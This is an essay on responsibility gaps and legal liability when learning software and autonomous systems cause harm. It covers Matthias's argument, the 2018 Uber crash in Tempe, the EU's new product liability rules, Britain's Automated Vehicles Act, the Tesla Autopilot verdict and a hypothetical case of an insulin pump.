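Most of the philosophical dispute is about blame. A responsibility gap occurs when somebody seems to deserve blame for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The operating manual describes how the machine will behave. If it behaves that way and somebody gets hurt, the operator is responsible, because she could have predicted the result. If it behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible.

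No manual can describe what a machine will learn after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower keep adjusting to the building's traffic by trial and error. They leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer may have proved that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it couldn't have predicted this delay. It also couldn't have removed all such errors, because the lifts learn by making them.

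The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers of a learning machine can't control or predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. Its operators can't either.
4. So when such a machine does harm, neither its makers nor its operators deserve blame.

Matthias applied this to neural networks and, more strongly, to evolved programs, whose designers have even less control over the result. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, since tasks like medical diagnosis and traffic control are too complicated for simpler software.

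The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons that we can't blame the machine itself, because punishment makes no sense for something that can't suffer. He also went further than Matthias, concluding that an army shouldn't use a weapon if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. That conclusion is less convincing in medicine. Doctors prescribe drugs that occasionally kill through reactions nobody could have foreseen in that patient, and few people think they should stop.

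### Blame for deciding to use the software

Premise 1 is plausible, but it doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular outcome. A drunk driver doesn't know whether he will hit a pedestrian, or which one. He is still to blame if he hits one, because he chose to drive knowing that drunk drivers kill people. Similarly, the makers of unpredictable software choose to release it knowing that it is unpredictable.

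Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp developed this reply most fully, in a 2023 paper on the risks of autonomous machines. They argued that no blame is missing when such a machine does harm, because either the risk was acceptable and the harm is nobody's fault, or the risk was too high and the people who built or permitted the machine are indirectly to blame.

Matthias came close to conceding this in his footnotes. He accepted that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but called that a different point and added that there might be no safer kind to sell. He also dismissed statistics because a high success rate doesn't guarantee the absence of errors. But the maker of a life-critical system needs a success rate to decide whether to release it. Matthias's argument therefore excuses makers for an individual error, but not for releasing software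 that makes such errors too often.

The reply works well for frozen software. The makers can test the version that people will use and estimate how often it fails, and they know about a failure once it has occurred. Waymo may have had no reason to expect that two of its cars would hit the same towed pickup truck. If it had then left the software unchanged for a year, it would have had reason to expect more such collisions.

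Matthias's premises about control and prediction are most convincing for adaptive software. But its makers know how unpredictable it is, so they need a better justification for releasing it. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) advised against giving safety-related tasks in open, changing surroundings to systems that change their own goals. A company that did so anyway couldn't excuse itself by saying it had no idea what the system would learn. It would have a better excuse if it had proved strict bounds on the learning and had good reason to think everything within them was safe.

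Some harms are still nobody's fault. Suppose an operator tests its driverless cars thoroughly, and they seriously injure five people in a city where human drivers would have injured a hundred. Perhaps nobody is to blame for the five injuries, whereas many of the hundred would have been the fault of careless or drunk drivers. It would be perverse to prefer the hundred injuries because someone is to blame for a larger share of them.

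### Harm with many contributors

A second reply is that the responsibility gap is an old problem. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computing in 1996, long before neural networks were common in products.

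If several contributors were careless, there is no gap in responsibility, because each can be fully to blame for their own carelessness. Blaming one doesn't reduce the blame the others deserve. Responsibility is harder to assign when every contributor acted reasonably but the combination of their actions was dangerous.

A swarm with parts from several makers can easily fail even when each maker has tested its own parts and found no fault. Suppose delivery robots from three companies meet at a hospital entrance, each waits for the others to move, and together they block an ambulance. If the hospital bought all three kinds, it chose the combination and should have tested it. But if the robots arrived from the public pavement, nobody chose the combination, so nobody can be blamed for choosing it.

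Kemp, in *Safer Complex Systems workshop 2020*, reported the same difficulty in infrastructure. Regulation often assumes that some person or organisation is responsible for a system, but in many complex systems each part has its own management, which is not committed to the safety of the whole. The blockage caused by the hospital robots may leave a real responsibility gap, at least the first time it happens. It doesn't require learned software, since three short hand-written programs could also cause it. The city can still close the gap for the future by requiring the companies to test their robots together.

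### Several gaps, or none

In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved can't explain to others what they did and why.
- **Public accountability:** officials can't explain to citizens a decision that relied on software.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who design and use the software don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't carry it out.

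The division is useful because each gap needs a different remedy. A hospital that can't explain an alarm needs better records, and engineers who think safety is somebody else's job need clear duties. Punishing someone after an accident wouldn't provide either.

Daniel Tigard argued in the same year that there is no responsibility gap. In his view, holding someone responsible covers several practices, so when blame is inappropriate, people can still demand explanations or corrections. They can even treat a machine as responsible in a limited sense, by restricting or correcting it.

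How far this works depends on the software. After an accident with frozen software, investigators can run the same version again on the recorded inputs. With adaptive software, they can do this only if the makers kept a copy of the version that was running. When robots from several companies are involved, nobody may be able to explain what the robots did together, even if each company can explain its own. Tigard's reply also leaves out whether anybody did wrong, which a family may still reasonably want to know after receiving an honest explanation and a promise of better software.

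John Danaher argued in 2022 that a responsibility gap may be welcome in tragic choices, where every option wrongs somebody, such as deciding which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed. People who make such choices may carry the guilt for years, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare them. With frozen software, however, somebody has already set the machine's priorities, so the choice has moved to another person. With adaptive software the priorities may shift without anyone having approved them, which makes the gap more real but also less welcome. Danaher's argument doesn't apply to the blocked hospital entrance, where nobody faced a tragic choice, or to ordinary mistakes such as failing to recognise a pedestrian.

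### From an incomplete specification to missing blame

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, traced responsibility gaps back to the design stage. They started with the "semantic gap", the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its makers manage to specify. They attributed this gap to complicated and changing surroundings, complicated software, and the transfer of decisions from people to the software.

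The semantic gap undermines both conditions for blame, control and knowledge. Makers have control in the relevant sense only if the system's behaviour reflects their intentions, which is unlikely if they couldn't put those intentions into a specification. They also need to know what the system will probably do, and sometimes they don't even know what it should do. For example, a car may have to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. Human drivers use their judgement, but the makers of a driverless car have to decide in advance what it should do.

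Their medical example was AI Clinician, a program that advises on treating sepsis. It uses 48 measurements to assign a patient to one of 750 states and recommends amounts of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The intention is to cure the patient, but the program can use only the current numbers in the electronic record. The record omits some fluid losses, so the program may recommend more fluid when a doctor could see that the patient already has too much.

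Burton and colleagues also described a liability gap, in which the victim bears the loss because nobody is legally liable for it. If a hospital replaces an employee with software, a patient may lose the claim they would have had if the employee had been negligent.

Burton and colleagues suggested narrowing the responsibility gap with reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy. A team of engineers, lawyers and people who know the task would judge specific borderline cases supplied by simulations, compare their judgements with general principles, and revise either until the two were consistent. The makers would then understand better what they wanted and have more control over what they built. Burton and colleagues acknowledged that the method doesn't deal with harm caused by events after the design stage.

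The method would also make it easier to tell unavoidable gaps in a specification from careless ones. Makers aren't to blame for failing to define a pedestrian in pixels, because nobody can do that. They are careless if they leave out the fact that people sometimes cross the road away from a crossing, since anyone could write that down.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving system, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system registered:

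| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
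| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Safety driver turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour when it first detected Herzberg and at 39 when it hit her. The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

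Uber deliberately delayed braking because it was worried about false alarms. In an emergency, the system held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over, but it didn't alert the driver when that second began. If braking within its set limit could no longer prevent a collision, the system would only sound an alarm and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

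The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't give one system priority. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

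That left the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, as the main safeguard. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and for 34 per cent of that time she was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening to the programme and had been checking work messages on another phone.

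Uber put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the drivers, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. Even so, they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules in under a year. The NTSB found no sign that anybody had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees, but no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager.

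The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against inattention as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. These are findings about causal responsibility, and the NTSB expressly doesn't assign blame.

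Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company, and at the end of 2020 Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

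The crash is a poor example of a responsibility gap. Every car in the fleet ran the same version of the software, and people had chosen the rules that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and delayed the braking. Those people could also have foreseen the danger. Uber trained its drivers to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and drivers told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely. The problems were also fixable, since by December 2018 Uber had changed both rules and made Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own system.

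It is harder to say which people at Uber deserve blame. An engineer may have accepted the one-second delay because an attentive driver would be ready to brake. Managers removed the second person partly because a new tablet had made the work simpler. Each decision may have seemed reasonable to someone who didn't know about the others, but together they left one bored person as the last defence. A safety manager's job is to make sure that somebody considers such decisions together, and the people who ran the division are to blame for not having one.

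### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which the pilots suddenly had to take over when the autopilot disconnected.

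Vasquez's case fits this description only in part. She had no control over the braking rules, and the alarm 0.2 seconds before impact came too late to help her, but she could control where she looked. Four days later, the police ran a test under the same street lighting, and an officer driving the car slowly could see a person standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez therefore deserves some blame. But it was unfair that the courts dealt only with her, since the NTSB called long periods of distraction a typical effect of automation and found that Uber had done too little to prevent them.

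Doctors may be in a similar position. In 2024 Tom Lawton, an intensive-care doctor who had also worked on *Mind the Gaps*, and colleagues warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI. The doctor has little time to assess the software's recommendation and no way to see how it arose, but is legally accountable for the decision. Lawton and colleagues were arguing about where present arrangements may lead, and did not show that courts often treat doctors this way.

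When a doctor follows bad advice from software, a court can hold her liable if it considers her reliance unreasonable. If it considers her reliance reasonable, the patient can be left with no compensation, which is the liability gap. Morally, a doctor deserves blame for what she could have noticed. If AI Clinician recommends more fluid for a patient who is visibly swollen with it, she should refuse. If the recommendation is wrong because of an undetected fault in how the software learned, she isn't to blame merely because she was the last person to approve it.

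Burton and colleagues described a dilemma for doctors who use advisory software. A doctor who works out her own answer every time gains little from the software, but if she accepts its answers without thinking, it is no longer just advisory. A hospital that wants her to take real responsibility has to give her time to disagree with the software and must not penalise her for doing so. Otherwise, the hospital should take responsibility for the recommendations itself.

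### Deciding in advance who is responsible

Several proposals would settle responsibility before anyone gets hurt. Burton and colleagues wanted the safety case to state how responsibility is divided between the maker, the operator and the user. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) proposed extending this kind of structured argument from safety to ethics, so that developers would have to argue in advance that using the system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable.

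A more direct measure is to have a named person sign the safety case. England's health service already requires something similar for health software. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, has to approve the manufacturer's safety case. The signature makes one person answerable for the decision to release the network, which somebody does control, although it can't give anyone control over what the network does a year later. It also makes it harder for each department to assume that another has checked.

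Signatures can be worthless, however. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and that the independent adviser had supported it without reading the reports. The aircraft's faults had nothing to do with learned software, but the same thing could happen with a safety case for a neural network, which few people can assess. The Ministry of Defence later gave named officers personal responsibility for flight safety and the authority to stop flights.

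The signer needs that authority, because somebody who signs but can't delay a release, see the test results or hire an independent assessor is another moral crumple zone. The signer also shouldn't be the person whose main job is to keep the project on schedule, as Uber's head of operations would have been. Even a signer with enough authority can judge only the evidence that exists, and an honest one will sometimes have to refuse because that evidence is too weak. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still saw gaps between the assurance available for AI-based autonomous systems and for conventional ones, and expected extended methods to close them only partly.

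For frozen software, the signature can cover one version under stated operating conditions, and each update needs a new signature unless it stays within changes the signer has already approved. For adaptive software, the signer can only vouch for the monitoring and the limits on learning, so somebody must have a continuing duty to watch the results and the power to switch the software off. A swarm with parts from several makers needs someone responsible for the combination. If no company or public authority will accept that role, the swarm shouldn't operate where it could kill people.

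## Who pays under the law

When software injures somebody, courts decide who pays mainly through two kinds of claim, even if people agreed in advance who would answer for the software. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that someone was careless. In a strict product liability claim, she has to show that the product was defective, and the maker can then be liable even if it was careful. In either case, she also has to show that the carelessness or defect caused her injury.

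### Carelessness and foresight

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described carelessness as a comparison of costs, in a case about a barge that had broken loose from its mooring. On this test, leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose 50,000 people wear an insulin pump that learns, and a hand-written cap on its doses would cost the maker $200,000 a year. If each uncapped pump has a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing its wearer, and the court values a life at $10 million, the expected loss is $500,000 a year and leaving out the cap is careless. If the chance is one in 100 million, the expected loss is only $5,000. Testing often can't show which figure is right. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but they face the same uncertainty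 when they ask what a reasonable company would have done.

The maker can be liable even if it did not foresee the exact accident. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, the vapour exploded and a boy was severely burned. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held their employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. An overdose is just as foreseeable with any insulin pump, even if nobody could have predicted how the software would cause it.

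It is usually harder to show what the maker should have done differently. The developers of a neural network make hundreds of choices about data and training. A patient has to find one that was careless and show that a better choice would have prevented her injury.

### Defects that nobody can explain

American courts generally distinguish defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A frozen network that computes a wrong dose rarely has a manufacturing defect, because every copy is what the maker intended to ship. An injured patient therefore has to challenge the design, and many states require her to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. This is difficult to show for a differently trained network, since retraining may cause other errors, but much easier for a dose cap or a simple runtime monitor.

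A wrong output does not automatically make a program defective. Suppose a program misses 5 per cent of cancers and radiologists miss 10 per cent. The program's maker will argue that it is safer than the doctors it assists. A patient whose tumour the program missed may reply that any radiologist would have seen it. Courts have little experience in choosing between these comparisons.

Causation can defeat a claim even when the defect is certain. If wearers have severe low blood sugar at a rate *r*₀ with sound software and at a higher rate *r*₁ with faulty software, the chance that the fault caused a particular episode is roughly

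(*r*₁ − *r*₀)/*r*₁

With 10 episodes per 100 person-years before the fault and 15 after it, the fault caused a third of the later episodes. A court that requires a cause to be more likely than not would still reject every claim based on these figures alone. The pump's log is better evidence because it shows what dose the patient received and when. The outcome may therefore depend on whether the patient can get the log.

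### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which left products placed on the market that day under neither set of rules. A correction in May 2026 fixed the error.

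Software now counts as a product, whether it runs inside a pump or on a distant server. Free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for it. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but companies cannot.

When deciding whether a product is defective, a court has to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals of the European Union's Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer therefore has to pay even if the unpredictability might excuse it from blame. The recitals guide courts but don't bind them in the way the articles do.

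The recitals also state that people may expect particularly high safety from life-sustaining medical devices. If one device proves defective, a court may treat others from the same production series as defective without examining each one. This approach works better for frozen software than for adaptive software, although a patient whose pump has kept learning can still argue that all the pumps share a faulty learning method.

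Once an injured person has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and present it in an understandable form. The most useful evidence would probably be dose logs, test results and a history of updates.

The court has to presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions holds:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. This includes leaving out a log that the law requires.
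- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The maker may try to rebut any of these presumptions. The claimant still needs some evidence to show likelihood, so a patient who has only the one-in-three figure may lose under these rules too.

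The maker of an ordinary product can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. A maker can't use this defence for software within its control, and it keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. It is then liable for a bad update and for failing to supply one that safety required. This could tempt a maker to give up the ability to update its products, which would make them less safe. But it would still have to explain why it sold a product that could learn dangerous behaviour and that nobody could correct.

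The most important remaining defence is that the defect was undiscoverable. The maker has to prove that even the most advanced knowledge available, not just its own, would not have revealed the defect at the time of sale or while the product was within the maker's control. Countries may keep existing laws that deny this defence, or remove it for particular kinds of product in the public interest.

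### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

Each country must turn the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (Eversheds Sutherland, 2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished on 3 November and found no significant progress in 13 countries. It missed Germany, which had published its Act a week earlier (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026), so at least three countries were ready. Sweden's government did not propose its law until mid-October (Regeringskansliet, *Stärkt skydd för den som drabbas av skador från bristfälliga produkter*, 2026). Ireland promised to meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

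The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and an injured person can't enforce it directly against a private company. Judges in a country that is late have to interpret the old law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows. If this doesn't give the injured person the Directive's protection, she may have to sue the government for the delay.

The national versions also differ. German courts can order disclosure from the maker and from outsiders such as suppliers and safety authorities. Eversheds Sutherland found that Finland and Sweden had dropped the word "excessive" from the test for difficulty of proof, which would make the presumption easier to obtain.

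The Directive doesn't cover carelessness by a hospital or anyone else who merely uses the software. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such cases. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so negligence claims remain under national law, without these aids. A patient in the EU may now find it easier to win against the software's maker than against a hospital that misused it.

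### The Automated Vehicles Act in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for driving before any crash occurs. A company seeking government authorisation for a self-driving car must put forward an "authorised self-driving entity", which is legally responsible for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. A "user-in-charge" sits in the car and must be able to take over when prompted, but is generally not responsible for how it drives until then. Journeys with nobody ready to take over need a licensed operator.

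The operator still has its own duties. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* gives the example of a lorry that leaves its depot with mud on a sensor and then fails to detect another vehicle. Investigators would ask why the operator let it out in that condition, as well as whether the software had failed.

Under the Act, authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. But techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reports that the detailed safety principles were still a draft in October 2026 and need Parliament's approval. The government put regulations on permits for driverless passenger services before Parliament in April 2026 and aims to have the whole Act working in 2027.

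### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

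In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, for a total of about $243 million.

Tesla appealed, blaming McGee's recklessness and denying that any defect caused the crash. The victims' side answers that the jury had enough evidence to find that the car was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the appeal court to overturn the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

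The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict against Tesla, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), which cites the American site Electrek. If the limit is based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the total falls to about $172 million. If it is based on the victims' whole compensation, about $129 million, the punitive damages are already within the limit.

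Business groups told the court that the verdict could stifle innovation, as Kang (2026) reported in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products. It is hard to call compensation a tax on innovation, because somebody bears the cost of the harm whether or not the company pays. The business groups' objection is stronger against the punitive damages, which are almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation.

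The verdict doesn't settle who pays when a driverless taxi crashes. A jury would have no driver to assign two-thirds of the fault to, so the company would probably bear more of it. Under the EU's new rules, another person's fault doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the victim. If those rules had applied to the case the jury decided, the maker would have had to pay the victim in full and then try to recover the driver's share from him.

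Britain has tried to prevent the misunderstanding about Autopilot that the victims' side alleges. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) reserves words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised vehicles. "Autopilot" isn't on the list, but a separate offence covers other marketing likely to make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

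### When federal approval blocks a claim

In 1976 the US Congress barred states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from federal ones or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this blocks most state injury claims over devices with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. A patient can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty.

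The Court had earlier allowed a patient's claims in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), which concerned a pacemaker cleared through the 510(k) route, because 510(k) mainly tests equivalence, not safety. Nearly all AI devices take that route, so their makers usually can't rely on *Riegel*. Insulin pumps have taken both routes. The iLet has 510(k) clearance, while Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, an earlier pump that adjusts insulin automatically, received premarket approval in 2016.

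Patients can therefore bring the fewest claims over the devices that the FDA examined most closely. That is defensible if the examination covered what the device does in use, but harder to defend for software that has since changed. A maker with premarket approval and an approved change control plan could argue that both the plan and the updates made under it are protected from such claims. A maker that departed from the plan would have broken a federal requirement, and the patient could sue.

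Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota ruled on a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth over a program that predicts how long patients will need nursing care. The plaintiffs claim that the company used the program's predictions to cut off payment, although its contracts promised that clinical staff would make those decisions. The judge let the contract claims continue but held that federal Medicare law blocked most of the others. He did not decide whether the program was wrong.

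Another dispute is closer to an ordinary injury claim. Reuters reported in February 2026 that two Texas patients who had strokes after sinus surgery were suing over TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are and that had machine learning added to it. They allege it misled the surgeon. The company that now owns TruDi denies that the system caused any injury.

### An insulin pump that learned the wrong lesson

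Suppose that in 2027 a man in Germany buys a new insulin pump that keeps learning from his body. In 2028 he has an infection, which raises his need for insulin, and the pump learns to give more. When he recovers, it reduces the dose too slowly. One night his blood sugar falls so low that he has a seizure and suffers lasting brain damage.

His strongest claim is against the maker. He can ask the court to make the maker disclose the pump's log and learning history. If the log shows that the pump gave him six units overnight when two would have been enough, he can argue that it obviously malfunctioned. He can also rely on the presumption for technically complex cases. The court would then presume that the overdose caused his injury, because too much insulin typically causes this kind of harm. The maker can't argue that the fault arose after sale, because it can still send updates.

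The maker's best defence is that nobody could have discovered the fault, and its success depends on how the court describes that fault. If the fault is the particular pattern the pump learned from one man's infection, no test before sale could have revealed it. If the fault is that the pump could keep giving high doses after an illness, with no fixed limit to stop it, a competent engineer could have found it. The second description is more convincing, because infections are common and their effect on insulin needs is well known. The defence is weaker still if other wearers had already reported similar overdoses.

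The hospital that supplied the pump provided a service, so the claimant has to show that it was negligent, for example that staff ignored a safety notice or set up the alarms wrongly. But if the hospital had installed its own dosing software without the maker's consent, it could count as the manufacturer of the modified pump and be strictly liable.

His doctor is liable only for what a competent doctor would have noticed. He has a good claim if she had weekly reports showing repeated low blood sugar and did nothing, but probably none if the dangerous change happened two nights before the seizure.

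The man's own conduct can reduce his compensation, for instance if he negligently refused an update that would have prevented the overdose. But the maker should have expected that he might sleep through a quiet alarm. A warning in the manual doesn't make a defective pump safe, and the maker can't use a contract to exclude its liability to him.

The same injury would lead to different claims elsewhere:

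| Where he bought the pump | Can he claim without proving carelessness? | Can the maker argue that the fault arose after sale? |
|---|---|---|
| EU country with the new law | Yes | Not while it can update the software |
| Great Britain | Yes | Yes |
| United States, 510(k) clearance | In most states | Yes |
| United States, premarket approval | Usually only if the maker broke a federal requirement | Seldom matters, because most claims fail earlier |

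In Britain and America, the pump's buyer would answer that its faulty way of learning was there from the day he bought it. British law may also change. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the Commission's final report.

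### Insurance and compensation funds

Even a strong claim can take years, and it is worth little if the maker has gone bankrupt. Compulsory insurance deals with both problems. Under a 2018 British law, when an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was liable, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer, which has more money, more experience and similar cases to compare, takes on that dispute.

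Insurers need data that show whether the car or the person was driving. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls access to these data one of the most significant unresolved issues.

Insurers also depend on claims being mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 pumps and expects ten injuries a year, each costing €1 million. If the injuries are independent, a year with more than 25 of them will occur less than once in 50,000 years. Suppose instead that the injuries come from a bad update that injures 1,000 wearers in one year out of 100. The average is still ten a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes €1 billion. Insurance for a fleet that shares its software therefore needs very large reserves, a limit on payouts or a government guarantee. Makers can reduce the danger by sending each update to a few devices before the rest.

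A no-fault compensation fund pays injured people whether or not anyone was careless or a product was defective. New Zealand has run a general scheme for accidental injuries since 1974, and in return people there generally can't sue for compensation. Under the EU Directive, countries may use such schemes when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money. Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports a hearing at which Germany's consumer federation proposed creating an industry-financed fund if future cases show a need for one.

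A compensation fund suits harms that involve several companies, none of them at fault, such as when robots from three makers block an ambulance. The fund would still have to establish cause, for example by distinguishing low blood sugar caused by software from the low blood sugar that people with diabetes sometimes have anyway. It can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm if every maker pays the same levy. A sensible fund would charge makers with bad records more, and recover its payments from any company found liable.

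### Electronic persons

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced autonomous robots "electronic persons", which could themselves be liable for damage. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament called for the law to make clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

Supporters could point out that companies are legal persons too, although nobody thinks they have minds. But a company owns property that a court can seize, and its managers can change what it does. An insulin pump has no property or managers. Its maker would have to give it money to pay claims, which amounts to insurance. If the maker owed nothing beyond that money and it ran out, the injured man would be worse off than if he could sue the maker.
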